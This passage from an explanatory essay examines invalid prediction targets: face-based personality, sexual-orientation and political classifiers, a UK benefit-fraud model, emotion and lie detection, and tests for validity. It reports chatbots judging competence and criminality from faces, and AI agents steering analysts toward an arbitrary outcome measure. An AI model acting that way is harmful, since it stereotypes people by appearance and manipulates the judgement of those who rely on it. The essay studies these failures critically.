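Guenzel and colleagues list three possible links between face and personality. Genes may affect both, and so may hormones. People may also treat someone according to their face until the person starts to behave as others expect. The economists leave it to other researchers to find out which of these matter.

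But a face can affect a career without any link to personality. In Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, Todorov writes that people form an impression of a face in less than a tenth of a second and act on it. They are more likely to vote for politicians who look competent and to invest in people who look trustworthy. Recruiters may likewise favour faces with certain jaws or haircuts. If they do, and the model gives those faces high scores, the scores will predict who gets good jobs even if they are unrelated to how anyone works. The controls for attractiveness and smiling remove only part of this effect, since a plain, serious face can still look competent.

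Career success may also have affected some of the photographs, since a well-paid graduate can afford a better photographer. Software estimated the men's average age in the photographs at 34, but they had finished their MBAs at about 30 on average, so many of the pictures were probably taken after the first job they supposedly predict.

An employer has reason to care why a forecast works, because a score can predict pay without measuring how well people work. Suppose 200 graduates all do equally good work, but recruiters like the faces of 100 of them and give that group jobs that pay 5% more. A model that recognises the favoured faces will forecast pay correctly. A firm that hires by the model's scores will get no better work, and the other 100 graduates will meet the same prejudice again. If many firms buy the model, the pay gap will grow and the forecasts will become more accurate.

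Some results favour the personality explanation. High conscientiousness goes with better schools and higher pay, and extraversion with higher pay but less academic success, as in studies with questionnaires. The 2026 paper adds that graduates earn more when their photo scores suit the demands of their occupation, which a general preference for handsome faces would not explain. However, recruiters may have ideas about what a salesman or an accountant looks like, and hiring on those ideas could produce the same pattern.

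The small effects fit both explanations. Suppose a photo score correlates at 0.24 with a trait, and the trait correlates at 0.10 with pay. If the score is linked to pay only through the trait, the score and pay will correlate at 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.024.

Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring the graduates' personalities with questionnaires and ratings from colleagues. If the photo scores work through personality, they should add almost nothing to a forecast that already includes good measures of it. Researchers could also test whether the scores predict the quality of work that people judge without seeing who did it, such as anonymous exams or code from remote programmers. If the scores predicted promotions but not the quality of this work, other people's reactions would be the likelier cause. A third test would be to send employers applications that are identical except for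 photographs edited to raise or lower the score. If employers invited one group to interview more often, that would show that they react to whatever the model detects.

The existing data allow only a weak version of the second test. Photo scores for conscientiousness correlate with MBA grades at 0.09 for men and 0.07 for women. Conscientious students tend to get better grades, so a good measure of conscientiousness should correlate more strongly with grades. Guenzel and colleagues instead count such low correlations as an advantage, because they mean that the scores add new information.

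In *Facial Analysis AI as Social Pseudotechnology*, Seppälä and Hirvonen (2026) reject the defence that a score only has to predict outcomes when the product is sold with a false or unsupported explanation. They count a technology as a pseudotechnology, even if it achieves its purpose, when there is no good reason to believe that it works through the features its makers claim. Software that forecasts pay would qualify if its makers said that it measured personality but could not support that claim. A vendor could avoid the charge by selling a "face score" and never mentioning personality. Buyers would then know that they were sorting applicants by their faces, and would have to decide whether they could defend doing so.

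### Sexual orientation

The same dispute arises over sexual orientation, a property that certainly exists. Wang and Kosinski's 2018 classifier had to pick out the gay person from a pair of photographs, one of a gay person and one of a straight person. It was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, and with five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. The labels came from what people had said about themselves on a dating site, which is much better evidence of sexual orientation than police records are of criminality. Critics mainly disputed what the classifier had detected.

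For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and this difference alone was enough to pick out the lesbian from a pair of one lesbian and one straight woman 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost equal to the classifier's 71%. Grooming and lifestyle could therefore explain the classifier's whole result for women from single photographs, although the survey does not prove that they do. The paper gives no such figure for men.

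They also suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below, which makes the chin look larger. Leuner (2018) tested this idea in *A Replication Study* with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites and found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation. Leuner's main classifier reached 68% for men and 77% for women, so women were easier to classify this time. A model given only very blurred pictures still reached 63% and 72%. Broad areas of colour in the face and background were therefore enough to get most of the advantage over guessing, which is hard to explain by bone structure alone. But a model that used only the positions of facial features did about as well as the one given blurred pictures, and Leuner leaves open how much of the accuracy comes from face shape and how much from grooming.

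Kosinski and Wang reply to their critics in *Author Note* that their classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures as on dating pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answer that people choose both kinds of picture themselves. Human judges guessed men's orientation correctly about 58% of the time from photographs the men had posted, but 52% of the time from photographs posted by friends. Testing the classifier on such photographs would show whether its accuracy also falls. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object more broadly that such studies take something inherently social out of its context.

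### Political orientation

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) tested an algorithm on profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given one liberal and one conservative, the algorithm identified them correctly in 72% of pairs, and in 69% when both had the same age, gender and ethnicity. Human judges in earlier studies were right 55% of the time. Head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair together predicted orientation with only 59% accuracy, so the algorithm must have used other information too. A later paper, *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, noted that no study had yet mapped which parts of a picture such classifiers use.

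A laboratory study provides the best evidence that grooming is not the whole explanation. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) analysed laboratory photographs of 591 people recruited at an American university. The participants wore black T-shirts, shaved off facial hair, removed makeup, tied back their hair and relaxed their faces. The correlation of 0.22 mentioned earlier comes from this study, after controlling for age, gender and ethnicity. Human raters did almost as well, at 0.21. The same model predicted the orientation of 3,401 politicians from ordinary portraits, with a correlation of about 0.13.

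A correlation of 0.22 is enough to pick the more liberal of two random people about 57% of the time, compared with 72% for the profile pictures. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier study left out centrists and used far more training data. Still, the gap suggests that much of the signal in profile pictures comes from how people present themselves.

The remaining signal may have sources other than an inborn link between face and politics. Research assistants sorted the participants only into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", so differences in ancestry among white participants could be related to both their features and their politics. Kosinski and colleagues also mention that other people's reactions to a face affect income and status, which affect political views. Removing a participant's makeup does not remove the effects of years of such reactions.

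### A warning about privacy

Kosinski says he does this work to warn people. In their note, Kosinski and Wang write that they were "terrified" by the accuracy of their classifier, and that they used the kind of software that companies and governments already have. Kosinski argues that it matters little for privacy whether an algorithm uses permanent features or passing expressions, because nobody can keep changing their expression to avoid it. He is right that if the police in a country that persecutes gay men correctly identify a man as gay, it makes no difference to him whether the algorithm relied on his jaw or his glasses.

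The explanation for the classifier's accuracy affects who is in danger and what they can do about it. If the classifier relies on grooming and choice of photograph, it is a greater threat to an openly gay man on a dating site than to a man who hides his orientation and appears only in a passport photograph. If it relies on bone structure, both men are exposed and neither can do much about it. Todorov objects that the study only shows that software can recognise openly gay people from pictures they posted themselves. He fears that claims of real physical differences will encourage repressive governments to use such software.

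People whom the software wrongly identifies are also in danger. Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. If a classifier scored them as accurately as theirs did with five photographs per man, 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores would be gay and 53 would not.

### When a forecast is enough

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments so it can phone them the day before. It records whether each patient comes, which lets it check its predictions against later months. It does not need to know what makes patients reliable or why they miss early appointments more often. Prediction alone is enough here because the outcome is a recorded event, the setting is stable and the clinic makes no claim about anyone's character.

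If any of these conditions changes, the clinic needs more evidence. A model that works in one city may fail in another where the buses are better. The clinic's own phone calls will also change who attends, so it will have to avoid calling some patients to find out whether the forecasts still hold. If doctors start to take a high score to mean that a patient is unreliable, and refuse that patient a demanding treatment, they are making a claim about character and need evidence that missed appointments reflect unreliability and not, for example, a lack of transport.

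The sexual orientation classifiers predict a recorded statement, but only for people who chose to post their pictures, which is a different setting from a police camera. The Photo Big 5 meets none of the conditions when employers use it to choose staff. Its pay figures are estimates, its name implies that it measures character, and applicants who know that employers score their faces will edit their photographs. An employer could remove some of these problems by dropping the name and testing the scores against the recorded output of its own later recruits. Even then, managers might give better assignments to people whose faces they like, just as the hospital in the pneumonia case gave better care to asthmatics, so the employer would need a measure of output that managers' reactions to faces could not affect.

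## How do development teams end up with invalid targets?

A team can end up with an invalid target by using the data it already has, even if nobody on the team believes in physiognomy. For example, an employer may want to predict how well recruits work, apart from how managers react to their faces, but employers have often never recorded this. They do have figures for pay and promotion, so a data scientist can train a model on those instead. Other teams adopt a disputed theory from another field, or ask a general-purpose model to judge people without training anything themselves.

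### Using the records a hospital already has

In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) asked why researchers build medical prediction tools that cannot serve their purpose. They searched for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 on models that use the free text in patients' records to support clinical decisions, and ten met their criteria. For each, they worked out what the model should predict, given its clinical goal, and compared this with the actual target variable. In three of the ten, the target did not fit the goal.

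One team wanted to detect depression in cancer patients early, because doctors often miss it. But its data labeled patients as depressed only if a doctor had diagnosed them, so a model that matched the labels perfectly would miss the patients it was meant to find. Another team wanted to match people who had lower back pain with the best treatment. The data did not show whether any treatment had worked, so the model learned to predict which treatments clinicians had referred patients to. A third team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's priority rules, but trained its model on past decisions that often broke those rules.

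All three teams knew about the problem and discussed it in their papers. They described how someone could create better labels, for example by following back pain patients after treatment, but they lacked the time or money to do it. The time to ask what the target meant was when they first compared the clinical goal with the columns in the dataset. They saw the mismatch, but each team had other goals that the data could still serve, including publishing a paper. The referral model could save clinicians time even if it copied their mistakes. The back pain team could test whether adding text from the records improved its predictions, since that comparison only requires the same label throughout.

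These are reasonable goals for research, and other scientists benefit from reading about attempts that fell short. But the abstracts obscured the problem. The back pain abstract describes models "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", which they could not do. The other two abstracts are accurate but omit crucial facts, such as that the depression model learned only from diagnosed cases. A hospital manager who reads only the abstract could easily buy the wrong tool. Kernahan and colleagues also question the fallback goal of efficiency, because faster decisions may not help patients if they are no better. Their sample is too small to show how common invalid targets are, and they may have missed some because they could not inspect the datasets.

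### Fraud and honest mistakes

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also trained a classifier on its own past decisions. People who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can wait up to six weeks for their first payment, so many ask for an advance. Since May 2022 the classifier has scored these requests, and staff review those with high scores before paying. The department's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. It lists "historic Advances outcome data" as the source of the target, but the department withholds almost everything else about the training data.

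Fraud requires an intention to deceive. If the past outcomes include requests that staff refused because the claimant had misunderstood a question, the model has learned to treat honest mistakes as fraud. The department's statements make this plausible but don't prove it. Its annual report for 2021–22 describes a model that learns from historical fraud cases. But *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which analysed 51 freedom of information requests to the department, found that it had told requesters the model looks for "incorrectness or fraud". A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows an algorithm that learns from past claims containing fraud or error. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the National Audit Office reported that the training data included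 fraud referrals, which are suspicions rather than findings.

The department says its model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying risky requests, judging by the decisions of staff who review them. This figure means little without a breakdown of those decisions. Suppose staff check 1,000 random requests and find 10 frauds and 40 honest mistakes, then check 1,000 requests that the model flagged and find 10 frauds and 140 honest mistakes. The model has found three times as many incorrect requests, 150 compared with 50, but it is no better than chance at finding fraud. These numbers are invented, but the department has not published the breakdown needed to rule out a result like this.

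A label that mixes fraud and error may be good enough for choosing which requests to check. Catching a mistake early also helps claimants, because they have to repay any overpayment. The department mixes randomly chosen requests with the flagged ones and does not tell staff which are which, so the score cannot influence their decisions. The target becomes invalid only when someone reads the score as the probability that a person is cheating. In October 2026 the department told a member of parliament that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing claims for review. That model will need an equally clear label.

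Whoever at the department wrote the rule that turned each past decision into a one or a zero could have asked whether a one meant deceit. But establishing intent takes an investigator's time. The department has also promised £14.6 billion of savings by 2030–31 from fraud, error and debt combined, so it gains from stopping an incorrect payment whatever the cause. Outsiders can hardly check what the label means, because the department withholds details that it thinks fraudsters could exploit. Only 7 of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring studied received a full answer. The department eventually released an analysis that found differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but this doesn't show how many of the people the model flagged had lied.

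### Calling a measurement a prediction

Researchers who estimate poverty from satellite images often say they are "predicting poverty", although they want to know about poverty that already exists. The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug calls this predictive reframing. A measurement of poverty succeeds if it is close to how poor people are, whereas a prediction only has to match the figure in a survey. Researchers who call their work prediction can therefore report excellent results without asking whether the survey measured poverty well.

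For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in late 2023, eight from education and seven from healthcare. Each described a past project and then planned an imaginary one, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk" from a given list of variables. Partway through, the interviewer showed them how accurately a model could predict each possible outcome and asked whether they would still choose the same one.

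The data scientists usually began with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, rather than defining the target first and collecting data to fit it. Guerdan and colleagues compare this to bricolage, the practice of making things from whatever is at hand. Besides validity, the data scientists wanted a target that a model could predict accurately, that was simple to explain and maintain, that would work in other places, and that did not cost too much. Several had a fixed minimum for accuracy, and one continued a project only if the AUC reached 0.7. Nobody had a similar cutoff for validity, and they were more willing to compromise on it, especially when they thought little was at stake.

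One way to reach the minimum was to change the target. A healthcare researcher wanted to predict "health complications" from diabetes and first chose heart disease. When that proved hard to predict, the researcher switched to kidney disease, which was closely related to the blood measurements already in the dataset. The new target was easier to predict partly because the inputs overlapped with its definition. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

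Swapping targets can be sensible, since some outcomes are unpredictable. But a team that keeps whichever target scores highest will tend to select targets whose labels can be predicted from how the data were collected. Wu and Zhang's criminality network would have passed a minimum AUC of 0.7 because it scored 0.954, but its photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources. Kachur and colleagues' personality model at least had questionnaire answers as labels, yet it would have failed because it ranked two people correctly only 58% of the time.

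Other data scientists built their target from several variables. One wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, and defined it as the gap between their school grades and the grades predicted by their admission test scores. Students with lower grades than predicted counted as having a poor work ethic. They were later more willing to copy homework and less likely to stay at college, which is some evidence for the label. But illness, a job or a bad school could also lower a student's grades relative to their test scores and make the student more likely to drop out.

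Guerdan and colleagues disagree with Mussgnug's suggestion that data scientists avoid questions of validity. Many of their interviewees asked good questions without using the technical terms. One pointed out that a long stay in an emergency department may reflect a shortage of staff rather than how sick the patient is. Another printed out student essays and asked former teachers to explain the marks. A developer of reading software, who had proper test scores from only a few schools, predicted reading ability from pupils' work in an early lesson and checked the predictions against those scores. One team abandoned a model for coeliac disease after noticing that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so it may include more careful people than usual.

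The best time to question a target is when a team replaces it, because the team must then decide whether the old name still fits. A model that predicts kidney disease could be called a kidney disease model, but the people who commissioned the work still want to know about "health complications", which creates pressure to keep the broader name. Colleagues may also resist a more careful measure. One data scientist built a statistical model of student engagement from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it showed that their new features had not helped. They preferred a single outcome they regarded as "hard data".

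### Borrowing a theory of emotion

Emotion recognition software takes a picture of a face and outputs a word such as "angry". To get labels, developers usually ask actors to pose emotions or pay people to choose a word for each photograph. Neither method records what anyone felt. The developers rely on a psychological theory, associated above all with Paul Ekman, that a few basic emotions each have a characteristic facial expression shared by all people.

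Psychologists disagree about this theory. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), whose own views had differed, reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to that emotion, and whether both hold across cultures and situations. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. The review concluded that nobody can confidently infer what a person feels from facial movements alone.

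Suppose that employees are angry in 100 of 1,000 video calls. They scowl in 30 of those calls and in 90 of the 900 calls in which they are not angry. A developer could truthfully sell software that detects scowls perfectly as a scowl detector. If the software labeled every scowl as anger, however, it would miss 70 of the 100 angry calls, and three quarters of its "angry" labels would be wrong. Better cameras or more photographs would not solve this problem, because the software already detects scowls perfectly. The 30% rate of scowling during anger comes from research, but the other numbers are hypothetical.

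Defenders can point out that some association is better than none, and that software may do better if it also uses the voice and the situation. That may be so, but to show it, they would need a record of what people felt that does not come from someone looking at their faces. Photographs with emotion words attached are already available, so a programmer can train a classifier without ever reading the psychology. The programmer could have asked what "angry" meant when downloading the labels: that the person was angry, or that a stranger thought they looked angry. A vendor has little reason to raise this, since an employer will pay more for a system that detects anger. (The European Union now bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.)

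### Detecting lies

Lie detection requires even more assumptions. Ekman argued that people who hide an emotion reveal it in microexpressions, facial movements that last a fraction of a second. For a camera-based system to detect lies this way, lying must cause a particular emotion, the emotion must show in the face, and honest people must not show it. But honest travellers may fear a border guard, and a practised liar may feel nothing.

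The American airport security agency screened passengers for signs that they were terrorists before anyone had shown that the method worked. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* recounts that the agency launched the programme in 2007, watched for 94 signs, including microexpressions, and had spent $900 million on it by 2013. Critics objected that the programme had no scientific validation, and it led to racial profiling. Agency officials could have asked for evidence that it worked before training the first officers, but after the attacks of 2001 they were under pressure to do something visible. Because so few passengers are terrorists, the programme could also run for years without a clear failure.

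People are poor lie detectors. In a 2006 analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly tell lies from truths 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. In December 2026 The Skeptic concluded that AI is no better. One of the larger recent tests, a set of twelve experiments reported by David Markowitz and Timothy Levine in 2025, supports this. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people lying or telling the truth, and its best accuracy was about 58%, for statements about friends. When it judged interviews with people suspected of cheating in a game, it labeled more than three quarters of them as liars.

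Newer models may do better, particularly if they can check what someone says against known facts, which is a different task from reading a lie in a face. Experiments on lying also have a problem with their labels, because researchers usually know who lied only when they told people to lie or set up a situation that tempted them. A system that did well on students lying about a game would still need testing on travellers with something serious to hide. Police and border agencies rarely learn the truth about the people they question, so their records cannot supply the labels. Vendors also have an incentive to quote accuracy figures from the laboratory. The polygraph, which American law restricts in hiring, has a similar history.

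### Asking a general-purpose model

An employer can now judge applicants by their faces without a specialised product, by uploading two photographs to a chatbot and asking which person is more competent. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) studied how chatbots respond to such requests, in thirteen experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic.

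Most of the faces were computer-generated and came from earlier research on first impressions. Those researchers had collected ratings of many faces, worked out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, and altered ten base faces to have more or less of those features. Lehr and colleagues showed the models two versions of the same face at a time, 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart, and varied which came first. The people did not exist, so neither could really be more competent. The table shows how often each model chose the face that people would be expected to find more competent, compared with 50% by chance.

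| Model | "Which person is more competent?" | Advice on whom to hire, fund or trust with savings | The same advice when the faces were most alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% | 69% |

The advice concerned three decisions: choosing a university president, investing in a technology start-up and picking someone to manage a retirement portfolio. Lehr and colleagues thought that newer models might avoid the error by reasoning, but GPT-5's advice followed the faces more closely than GPT-4o's did. The researchers estimate that people would choose the expected face only about 63% of the time. The comparison between people and models is rough, because the human figure comes from ratings by many people who disagree, while a model's repeated answers are more like those of one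 person with fixed tastes.

Only GPT-4o answered questions about crime. The researchers asked it which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 69% of 540 trials. That rose to 91% when the faces differed most and fell close to chance when they differed least. The researchers had removed questions that the model refused to answer, so the result does not show how often it would refuse such requests. GPT-4o also judged which of two rhesus macaques was more trustworthy, and in 66% of trials it picked the one that people had rated as nicer.

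These judgements likely come from online text and pictures. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) found human-like impressions of faces in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The models with the largest training set mostly had the impressions closest to people's own. Nobody at these companies had to choose trustworthiness as a target variable or collect labels for it. A developer of a dedicated classifier has to decide which photographs to label "criminal", which gives them a chance to ask what the word means. With a general-purpose model, the only such chance comes when the user types the question. The answer arrives in seconds and costs almost nothing, and a user who knows that the model refuses some requests may take an answer as a sign that the question was reasonable.

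### Letting a model choose the target

Analysts also ask language models to write code for new prediction systems, which can leave the choice of target to the model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether models detect one fault, in which past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes, as intensive care did for the asthmatics with pneumonia.

One example is a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which reports to investigate. They need to know how likely it is that someone will report the child again if they don't investigate. In the records, staff did investigate some reports, which may have prevented another one. Staff need E[Y(0) | X], where X is what they know about a child and Y(0) is whether another report would follow without an investigation. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], where Y is whether another report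 followed, given whatever staff did at the time. A simple remedy is to train only on the children whose reports staff did not investigate. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if staff left some reports of every kind uninvestigated.

Zhang and Coston gave eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic similar tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment, with seven versions of each request. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, also graded all the answers, and its grades for the code nearly always matched a researcher's. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method when the request gave only general background and when the request also explained in plain language how past decisions affected outcomes and how staff would use the predictions.

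| Task | Six older models, background only | Six older models, with explanation | Five newer models, background only | Five newer models, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

The newer models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are clearly able to apply the remedy but often do not do so unprompted. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better on employment because that dataset is famous in research on cause and effect, so the problem may have appeared in their training data. Given only the background, the newer models often described the problem and then wrote code that did not address it, as they did in 57% of the child-welfare answers. Most of those answers warned that the code would not estimate the risk if there were no investigation, but an analyst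 who copies only the code will miss the warning.

The study does not show whether models would question a bad proxy. In the healthcare task, the outcome was the cost of care, and an answer could use cost as a proxy for need and still count as correct. Zhang and Coston tested for the effects of past decisions because this fault has a concrete remedy in code. A model that passes their test could therefore still build a system with an invalid target.

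The analyst's chance to ask what the target means comes before they send the request. With the newer models, adding a few sentences about how staff will use the predictions was enough to correct this fault. But people use these tools to avoid spelling everything out, and the code will run and report good accuracy with or without that explanation. Analysts may also trust the model's choice too readily. In a randomised study by Anthropic, cited by Zhang and Coston, researchers instructed AI agents to favour a randomly chosen outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts working with the agents selected that measure.

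## Which tests can expose an invalid target?

Someone can test the finished system before people rely on it, whether a data scientist or a language model chose the target. The tests range in difficulty from one that needs only a second copy of the same file to one that would take decades. A failed test can end a project early, but a pass rules out only the faults the test can detect.

### Does the score stay the same?

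An applicant's personality does not depend on whether they saved their résumé as a PDF, so a personality score that changes with the file format is partly measuring the format.

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) checked two commercial products in this way in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. Humantic AI and Crystal infer applicants' personalities from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Both score four traits, including dominance and steadiness, and Humantic AI also scores the Big Five. The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 and used material from 94 graduate students in New York. They changed one thing at a time and correlated the scores before and after. They followed a standard textbook in requiring a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for a test used to make decisions about individuals. The table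 gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.998 |
| Nothing, but a month had passed | Identical scores | 0.96 to 0.998 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile in place of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 (27 people) |
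| The same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Two students' steadiness scores on Crystal roughly doubled when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and two others' roughly halved. Humantic AI, which advertised an accuracy of 80% to 100%, gave stable scores across file formats, but a LinkedIn link changed them drastically. To find out why, the researchers submitted documents containing only an email address that the product had already seen next to a LinkedIn link. It returned the same personality as before, so it was ignoring the document and using the stored profile.

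Both products let employers rank an applicant scored from a résumé against one scored from a LinkedIn profile. A difference between the same person's résumé and LinkedIn scores therefore counts against these products, even though some difference is natural because the two contain different text.

The equivalent test for faces is to use a second photograph of the same person. In *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies*, Kosinski had two pictures of each of 27,293 people. The ratios software measured from the two pictures correlated at only 0.60, or 0.76 for the 219 people with the sharpest pictures. Impressions of a face also vary between pictures. *First Impressions* (2018), a survey of research on judging personality from pictures, mentions a study in which attractiveness varied more between photographs of one person than between people. Developers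 rarely check for this variation. Novikov and colleagues found only one paper in their review that tested both reliability and links to outcomes in the conventional way.

Stability alone is weak evidence that a target is valid. A program that scored honesty by counting the letters in a surname would pass every test described so far. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) give a realistic example in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, where they asked language models to infer the Big Five personality traits from interviews with 555 American adults. One model's scores agreed almost perfectly across three runs (0.81 to 1.00, depending on the trait). But no model's score for any trait correlated above 0.25 with the participants' own questionnaire answers.

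A system can also be fairly accurate but unstable. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 job candidates, some better qualified than others, and presented each one's qualifications in up to five styles. Six small open language models scored the résumés. The best model ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but restyling the résumés changed 30% of its decisions. Restyling changed only 4% of the decisions made by an old keyword-matching formula, partly because the restyled résumés kept most of the keywords, but the formula ranked the stronger candidate higher only 49% of the time.

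A strict stability rule can also block sound decisions. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, had a language model assess invented interview answers and withheld its recommendation unless it reached the same verdict on three wordings of the same answer. The rule blocked eleven more recommendations, ten of which matched the reference judgement. An AI helped produce those judgements, so they are only a rough guide.

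### Cases with an obvious answer

A tester can also construct cases with obvious answers. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) gave eight AI platforms résumés from human resources, finance and fraud investigation, and asked them to rate each one for all three jobs. For the human resources job, a fast version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83 out of 100 and the finance résumé 24. A fast version of Grok gave the same two résumés 92 and 89. Grok also gave 92 to a service worker applying to be a finance director, whose résumé mentioned overhearing conversations about working capital. A similar résumé without the financial terms got 15. Webster had found no detectable racial or gender bias in this version of Grok, so it would have passed an audit that tested only for fairness.

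Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such cases systematically in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They wrote résumés that met the requirements of real job advertisements, then deleted required qualifications or added preferred ones, so that one candidate in each pair was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many models scored below 95%. Models also often picked a winner when the two candidates differed only in wording and signs of race or gender. Castleman and colleagues call a high score on their test necessary but not sufficient, since real candidates are rarely so easy to compare.

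A test built from obvious cases finds systems that cannot perform a meaningful task. Nobody could write such a test for predicting criminality from faces, because nobody knows what change to a face would make its owner more criminal. A developer who cannot construct one obvious case should doubt the target before training anything.

### Where each class came from

Another easy check is to count how many examples of each class came from each source. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper on labelling images if the classes come entirely from different sources. This rule would have excluded both studies of criminals' faces that reported accuracy of about 90% or higher.

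It would also have stopped work on a popular dataset for detecting family relationships. The dataset has 250 pairs of faces for each of four relationships, such as father and son, and the two faces in each related pair came from the same photograph. Other researchers showed that a program could beat several published methods by comparing the colours of the two pictures, without analysing the faces.

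A developer could technically comply with the rule by adding a few exceptions. Suppose that 490 of 500 "criminal" photographs come from the police and 490 of 500 "non-criminal" ones come from company websites. The classes no longer come entirely from different sources, but a program that recognised only the source would still be 98% accurate. A better check is to report how well the source alone predicts the label. This figure would still not account for unrecorded differences, such as the lighting in two police stations, or show whether a conviction is a good measure of criminality.

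The next step is to run the trained program on a third dataset whose members' labels are roughly known. Bowyer and colleagues did this and found that their classifier labeled 63% of presumably innocent people criminal. A result that absurd is enough to reject a classifier, but milder failures are ambiguous, because a program that detects a real eye disease may also do badly on pictures from an unfamiliar camera. Passing the test can also be misleading. If the classifier had labeled only 2% of the new portraits criminal, it might have done so because the portraits resembled the web photographs it had learned to label innocent.

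### Matched pairs and sealed test sets

Bowyer and colleagues think the search for criminality in faces is hopeless, but they suggest two more convincing designs for researchers who disagree. The first uses pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. The second takes someone with a record from a group photograph, such as a picture of a sports team, and pairs them with the most similar-looking person in it who has no record. In both designs, the program has to pick out the person with the record.

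The group photograph removes the main shortcut, because both faces come from the same camera, file and occasion. The two people may still differ in wealth or ancestry, and choosing a lookalike only partly corrects for this. Twins share their ancestry and usually their upbringing, but the researcher has to photograph both under the same conditions, or the source of the picture will again reveal the answer.

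The twin design is also a poor test of Lombroso's theory. If the same genes caused both crime and a criminal face, both twins would have that face, and the program would fail even though the theory was true. If it succeeded, it would probably be detecting something the twins did not inherit, such as the effects of prison. The group photograph is the fairer test of an inborn criminal face. Neither design improves the label, which is still a criminal record.

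Matched pairs are hard to find, so these studies would be small. With 200 pairs, a program that only guesses will usually score between 43% and 57%, and a developer who keeps adjusting the program can easily score above 57% by luck.

Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend a sequestered evaluation, in which someone else keeps the test data and allows only a few submissions. This prevents developers from choosing a version that scores well by chance. But like any held-out data, sequestered data cannot expose a shortcut that is present in both the training and test pictures.

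### A test against the wrong outcome

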